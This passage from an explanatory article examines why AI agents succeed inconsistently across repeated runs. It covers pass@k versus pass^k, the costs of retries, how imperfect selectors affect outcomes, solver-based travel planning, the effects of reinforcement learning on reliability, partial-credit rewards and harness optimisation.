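| Model | Per run | Per successful run | Per task passed in all 20 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $0.079 | $0.127 | $9.76 |
| GPT-5.4 | $0.086 | $0.131 | $6.80 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $0.170 | $0.291 | $7.45 |
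| Claude Opus 5 | $0.316 | $0.475 | $13.30 |

Eight runs of GPT-5.4 cost about 70 cents. That is trivial compared with the price of a holiday, but it may not be trivial for a company with millions of routine requests. Eight runs of o3-pro, an older model, would cost about $29.

The best value depends on whether the user can tell when a run has succeeded. If they can, the relevant measure is the price per successful run, and GPT-5.6 Sol is the cheapest of the 18 models. If they can't, they need a model that succeeds every time. GPT-6 Astra ranks only eighth on price per successful run but second on price per task passed in all 20 runs. The latter price is the cost of the whole experiment divided by the number of tasks passed in every run, so it is useful for comparing models but doesn't predict the cost of a future task. None of these estimates includes the harm that failed runs might do.

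### What an imperfect selector delivers

Suppose the agent makes up to eight attempts and the user receives the first output that the selector accepts. With a perfect selector, the user gets a correct output 1 − 0.72^8 = 93% of the time and nothing the other 7%. The agent makes 3.3 attempts on average, since it stops once it succeeds.

Now suppose the selector accepts every correct output but also 10% of the bad ones. Each attempt then has three possible results:

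correct and accepted: 0.28

wrong but accepted: 0.72 × 0.10 = 0.072

wrong and rejected: 0.72 × 0.90 = 0.648

The agent makes a second attempt only if the selector rejected the first, which has a probability of 0.648, and a third only if it rejected both, with a probability of 0.648². Adding up the chances over eight attempts gives

correct output delivered = 0.28 × (1 + 0.648 + … + 0.648^7) = 77%

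wrong output delivered = 0.072 × (1 + 0.648 + … + 0.648^7) = 20%

The remaining 3% of users get nothing. The same method gives the results for other selectors.

| Selector | Correct | Wrong | Nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (the user gets the first output) | 28% | 72% | 0% |
| Perfect | 93% | 0% | 7% |
| Rejects 10% of correct outputs, accepts no bad ones | 90% | 0% | 10% |
| Accepts 10% of bad outputs | 77% | 20% | 3% |
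| Accepts 67% of bad outputs | 37% | 63% | 0% |

A selector that rejects a good output can still find another on a later attempt, but accepting a bad output ends the search. Even with unlimited attempts, the selector that accepts 10% of bad outputs would deliver a correct one only 80% of the time (0.28/0.352).

The 67% in the last row comes from real failures. Li and colleagues found that in two thirds of failed runs, the agent had ended the conversation normally, changed at least one record, and received no explicit error from its last tool call. A selector based on those signs would be only slightly better than delivering the first output.

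The result also depends on the agent's own success rate, which falls to 7.7% with 50 constraints instead of 25. Bad outputs then far outnumber good ones, so the selector that accepts 10% of bad outputs delivers a wrong output 42% of the time and a correct one 35% of the time.

These calculations assume that every task has the same success rate. If the agent instead always passes 28% of tasks and never passes the rest, retrying the failed tasks can't produce a correct output, but it gives the selector more chances to accept a wrong one. Within eight attempts at such a task, the same selector accepts a wrong output 57% of the time.

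### Why hard constraints suit this method

Hard constraints suit generate-and-test, in which a model proposes outputs and a checker rejects those that break a rule. Programs can easily check many of the constraints even when a valid plan is hard to find. For example, finding hotels, trains and restaurants that fit a budget may take a long search, but a program can add up their prices in a fraction of a second. If programs can check all 25 constraints without error, the selector is perfect and the 93% is achievable.

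But the selector can enforce only the constraints it has been given. Suppose programs can check 20 of the 25, and the other five are available only to the benchmark's grader or, in real life, known only to the traveller. Within eight attempts, the agent produces a plan that meets the 20 checkable constraints 97% of the time. That plan has a 0.95^5 = 77% chance of meeting the other five, so the user gets an acceptable plan 75% of the time. Further attempts could raise this to 77% at most, so asking the traveller about the missing requirements would help more than generating another hundred drafts.

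*TravelPlanner* became an early test of these methods. *Large Language Models Can Solve Real-World Planning Rigorously with Formal Verification Tools* (Hao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) found that OpenAI's o1-preview alone produced passing plans for 10% of requests, even when given all the travel information. The paper also reports that LLM-Modulo, a framework that connects a language model to external critics and verifiers, reached 65% with o1-preview and 20% with GPT-4-Turbo.

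Hao and colleagues had the language model hand the search to a formal solver, Z3. The model turns the request into a list of steps, then into Python code that defines each constraint precisely. For a five-day trip to two cities, for example, the code requires the first journey to be on the first day, the last to be on the fifth, and the one between the cities to be on a day in between. Z3 then looks for a combination that satisfies every constraint. This system, using language models from 2024, passed 93.9% of the 1,000 test requests.

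Given enough time, the solver finds a plan that satisfies the constraints in the code, if one exists. The researchers allowed it at most 30 minutes per request. If the request was mistranslated into code, the resulting plan may not meet the original request.

A solver can also prove that a request is impossible, which repeated sampling can't do. It identifies the conflicting constraints, and the language model suggests a change, such as a larger budget or a different destination. In tests with simulated users, Hao and colleagues' system made an average of 81.6% of impossible requests solvable in one dataset and 91.7% in another.

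Later systems relied more on language models and scored lower. ATLAS passed 35.0% of the test requests in 2025, and the agent by Jeong and colleagues passed 65.6% of the smaller validation set in 2026.

These results don't show that planning methods got worse, because Hao and colleagues wrote examples showing the model how to encode almost all of the benchmark's constraints, whereas ATLAS has to identify them itself. A solver would do little to help GPT-5.6 infer the traveller's unstated needs, which is its main weakness on *TREK*.

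### Why the same agent passes and then fails

An agent that succeeded consistently wouldn't need a selector, so it helps to know why agents' results vary. Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026) studied this on OSWorld's desktop tasks in *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*. An agent using GPT-5 passed about 78% of the tasks at least once in ten runs, but only about 36% in all ten.

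In their main experiments, the researchers ran each task three times under the original conditions and three times under changed conditions. They compared the results task by task with two statistical tests. McNemar's test looks only at tasks that the agent passed in all three runs under one condition but not the other. If b tasks became consistent and c tasks stopped being consistent, the test computes

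χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c)

A value above about 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. If 60 tasks became consistent and 40 stopped being consistent, the value is 4.0, which is only just significant. If 20 became consistent and none stopped, the net gain is the same but the value is 20. The second test, Wilcoxon's, compares the number of passes on each task, so it also detects an improvement from one pass to two.

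Removing randomness from the model had mixed effects. The researchers set the temperature to 0 and used software that prevents other requests on the server from affecting the result. Pass^3 rose from 12.5% to 18.0% for OpenCUA and from 15.2% to 20.5% for UI-TARS-1.5, but fell from 22.2% to 16.6% for a small Qwen model. All three still passed some tasks on some attempts and failed them on others. Making each agent reuse one fixed plan had little further effect. Removing randomness can also make a model repeat the same mistake on every attempt.

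The table shows pass^3 for three stronger models under other conditions.

| Condition | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Kimi 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original tasks | 45.4% | 61.2% | 35.7% |
| Cosmetic changes to the environment | 41.6% | 55.7% | 35.5% |
| Clearer instructions | 57.6% | 67.3% | 38.2% |
| Clearer instructions and a plan based on earlier runs | 61.8% | 63.2% | 43.5% |
| The same, with the plan revised once more | 65.1% | 66.2% | 42.4% |
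| Up to five retries after a bare "failed" | 55.7% | 66.8% | 49.6% |
| Up to five retries with specific feedback | 63.2% | 70.6% | 63.4% |

Clearer instructions helped all three models. They raised GPT-5's single-run success rate from 57.6% to 68.1%, above the 64.5% it reached with up to five retries and no explanation. Some of GPT-5's apparent inconsistency therefore came from instructions that allowed several readings, only some of which the grader accepted.

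The size of that benefit depends on where the clarifications came from. The researchers wrote them from the benchmark's evaluation scripts, so the agent learned requirements that otherwise appeared only in the grader. A real user can give the same help by stating what they want, but only if they have thought of it. The feedback in the last row and the decision to retry also relied on the grader's verdict, so the retry results show what is possible with an excellent selector, not what an agent could do alone.

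To make planning steadier, the system compared successful and failed runs of a task and wrote a plan for the next ones. This helped two of the three models. GPT-5 kept improving and Kimi improved at first, but Claude did slightly worse than with clearer instructions alone. The researchers suspect that Claude often solved tasks by writing code whose effects weren't visible on the screen, so the model reviewing its runs gave incomplete advice. The method needs several earlier runs of the same task with known results, so it is most useful for recurring work, such as a monthly expense report.

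### What training changes

Training can make occasional successes more frequent, which is what users with only one attempt need. Researchers disagree about whether it also teaches a model to solve new problems. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025), Yue and colleagues tested models on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning problems before and after reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers. The trained models did better at small k, including k = 1, but the original models had higher pass@k at large k.

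Training can raise a model's pass@1 while lowering its pass@200. In a hypothetical example, a model starts with a 20% success rate on half its tasks and 2% on the rest, so its pass@1 is 11% and its pass@200 is 99%. Training raises the first rate to 80% but lowers the second to zero, because the model settles on methods that suit the first group. Its pass@1 rises to 40%, but its pass@200 falls to 50%.

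Yue and colleagues also found that the original models could already generate the reasoning that the trained models used. They conclude that the training drew on the original models' existing abilities and was limited by them. Distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's answers, did add new reasoning patterns.

*Elicitation or Expansion?* (Kim, Seo and colleagues, 2026) summarises the replies. Wen and colleagues found that training did broaden coverage when success required valid reasoning as well as a correct answer. This objection is serious because weak models can reach many correct final answers by luck at large k. Zhai and colleagues found broader coverage in agents that could use tools to gather information over several steps. In controlled experiments by Zhang and colleagues, the effect depended on what the model had seen in pre-training and on how hard the training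 tasks were.

Noukhovitch and colleagues provide some support for the original claim. They found that standard reinforcement learning helps least on hard problems, although giving those problems more attempts during training can improve this. Together, the studies suggest that training often makes existing abilities more reliable and can add new ones under the right conditions. The added reliability helps a traveller who gets only one plan, even when training adds no new abilities.

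### Do partial-credit rewards raise strict success?

A strict reward, which gives 1 for a fully correct output and 0 for anything else, teaches a model nothing if it never succeeds. Shen and colleagues had this problem on TRIP-Bench. In about 120,000 attempts at training tasks, DeepSeek-V3.2 produced only about 500 fully correct results. (After three rounds of feedback on its errors, it had produced about 9,000, which again shows how much a good checker can help.)

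Shen and colleagues therefore used partial credit in their reinforcement learning. At each turn of the conversation, the basic reward was

reward = g × (constraints met / constraints that apply)

where g is 1 if the plan is feasible and 0 if not. A later plan inherits much of an earlier one, so their method, GTPO, rewards the change from one turn to the next. An edit that takes a plan from 95% to 90% of its constraints scores −0.05, and one that takes a plan from 60% to 80% scores +0.20, even though the first plan is still better. GTPO also standardises the scores for each constraint and each turn.

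They first fine-tuned the models on correct examples, then applied different kinds of reinforcement learning. These are the loose and strict scores, in percent.

| Model and training | Easy tasks | Medium tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, untrained | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| Correct examples only | 32 / 3 | 5 / 0 |
| GTPO | 49 / 21 | 40 / 5 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, untrained | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| Correct examples only | 16 / 4 | 8 / 0 |
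| Ordinary reinforcement learning on single turns | 29 / 0 | 12 / 0 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning on whole conversations | 30 / 4 | 16 / 0 |
| GTPO | 35 / 13 | 18 / 0 |

With the larger model, GTPO raised the strict score on easy tasks from 3% to 21%, so a partial-credit reward can be compatible with strict success. The smaller model's results show that a higher loose score doesn't guarantee a higher strict one. Training on single turns nearly doubled its loose score on easy tasks, but its strict score fell from 4% to zero, and nothing raised its strict score on the medium tasks. The four-point drop could be chance if there are 100 tasks, but the contrast with the loose score is still striking.

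Partial credit can give the same score to agents that differ greatly in how often they succeed. An agent that always breaks exactly one of ten constraints averages 90%, and so does an agent that breaks two in half its runs and none in the other half. Training to maximise this average doesn't favour the second agent, although only the second ever produces an acceptable plan.

Li and colleagues tried the strict alternative on ThinkingBox. They gave a reward of 1 only if the final database was exactly right and the reply had any required features. Their method learns by comparing eight runs of the same task, so it gains nothing when all eight get the same result. If the model succeeds at a task 2% of the time, all eight runs fail 85% of the time. The researchers therefore left out training tasks that the model almost always passed or almost always failed.

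After 50 steps of training on 187 tasks outside the benchmark, Qwen3.8-27B's pass@1 rose from 51.7% to 60.8%. According to Kundu and Milletarì's post, the number of tasks it passed in all 20 runs rose much more, from 38 to 107 out of 507. On the hotel task described earlier, the trained model left the booking and payments untouched in all 20 attempts.

The effect on repeated success is larger partly for arithmetic reasons. Raising a task's success rate from 90% to 99% adds nine points to its pass@1 but about 70 points to its pass^20, which rises from 12% to 82%.

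No experiment here compares partial-credit and strict rewards on the same model and tasks. Partial credit probably helps when full successes are too rare to learn from, and a strict reward is probably safer once the model succeeds fairly often, because it rewards exactly what the user needs.

### Better harnesses and mixed teams

Developers can also improve an agent by changing its harness rather than its model. Kim and colleagues had Claude Opus 5 use records of earlier runs to rewrite the harnesses of smaller models over up to 20 rounds. They then asked whether each new harness made the agent succeed more often on tasks it could already solve, which they call elicitation, or solve a wider range of tasks, which they call expansion.

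On LawBench, where the model has to predict criminal charges, the new harness raised GPT-OSS-20B's pass@1 by 25 points but its pass@64 by only three. With the old harness, the model solved 53 of the 100 tasks at least once in 64 attempts. With the new one, it solved 49 of those and seven others. GPT-OSS-20B with the new harness beat the much larger GPT-OSS-120B with the old one by 16 points on pass@1 but trailed it by four on pass@64.

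The new harnesses sometimes did achieve expansion, producing gains that retrying with the old harness would not have. One question in HotpotQA, a set of questions that require information from several documents, is about the producer of the film *Blow Out*. The old harness repeated the original question in its second search and never found the right document in 128 attempts. The new one searched for the name it had just discovered, found the document 125 times and answered correctly 122 times.

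Hard questions benefited less. When Kim and colleagues optimised a HotpotQA harness for hard questions, pass@1 on those questions rose from 56.9% to 59.3%, but pass@128 stayed at 73.2%. A larger model with the old harness reached 78.0%. Harnesses can also become too specialised. The one that did well on LawBench scored 6 to 11 points below the original at pass@64 on three other sets of classification tasks. It allowed several labels per answer, which suits criminal charges but not bank queries that have a single correct label.

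A developer might hope that two different agents would cover each other's weaknesses. Magnuson, Kitanidis and Lee (2026), in *Pdb or Not to Be*, introduce a score called pass_X@k for testing this. It is the probability that at least one of k different agents passes when each makes one attempt. For two agents that pass a task c_1 and c_2 times in n runs each, the estimate for that task is

pass_X@2 = 1 − (1 − c_1/n) × (1 − c_2/n)

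The researchers compared an agent that finds bugs by typing shell commands with one that uses an interactive debugger, a tool for pausing a program and inspecting it. Each agent attempted the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified three times.

| Model | One shell run | Two shell runs | One shell and one debugger run |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 56.7% | 64.7% | 60.0% |
| Nemotron-3-Ultra | 56.7% | 62.7% | 60.3% |

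In a single run of each, the debugger agent solved some problems that the shell agent missed, but most of that difference was luck rather than a sign that the two were complementary. A second run of the shell agent added six to eight points, while a debugger run added only three to four. Adding a different agent is worthwhile only if it succeeds on the first agent's failures more often than the first agent would on a second try. The result applies to two models and one debugger, so other pairs may do better, but one run of each agent isn't enough to show it.

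### Why the gap doesn't measure room for improvement

A large gap between pass@1 and pass@k is encouraging because it means the agent can sometimes solve tasks it often fails. But the size of the gap is a poor forecast of how much the agent will improve, because the gap depends on k, which the evaluator chooses. Reaching pass@k through retries also requires a selector that always picks a correct attempt when there is one.

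Changes to an agent's setup can also raise its success rate above its original pass@k. The new LawBench harness solved seven tasks that the old one had never solved in 64 attempts, and the new search method made the *Blow Out* question almost routine. Clearer instructions can also turn consistent failures into successes. An agent with no gap between first-try success and pass@k might therefore still have a lot of room to improve if its failures share a cause that a developer can fix.

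A shrinking gap can also be misleading. In the invented training example, the gap between pass@1 and pass@200 fell from 88 points to 10, but pass@1 rose by only 29. The rest came from tasks the model could no longer solve.
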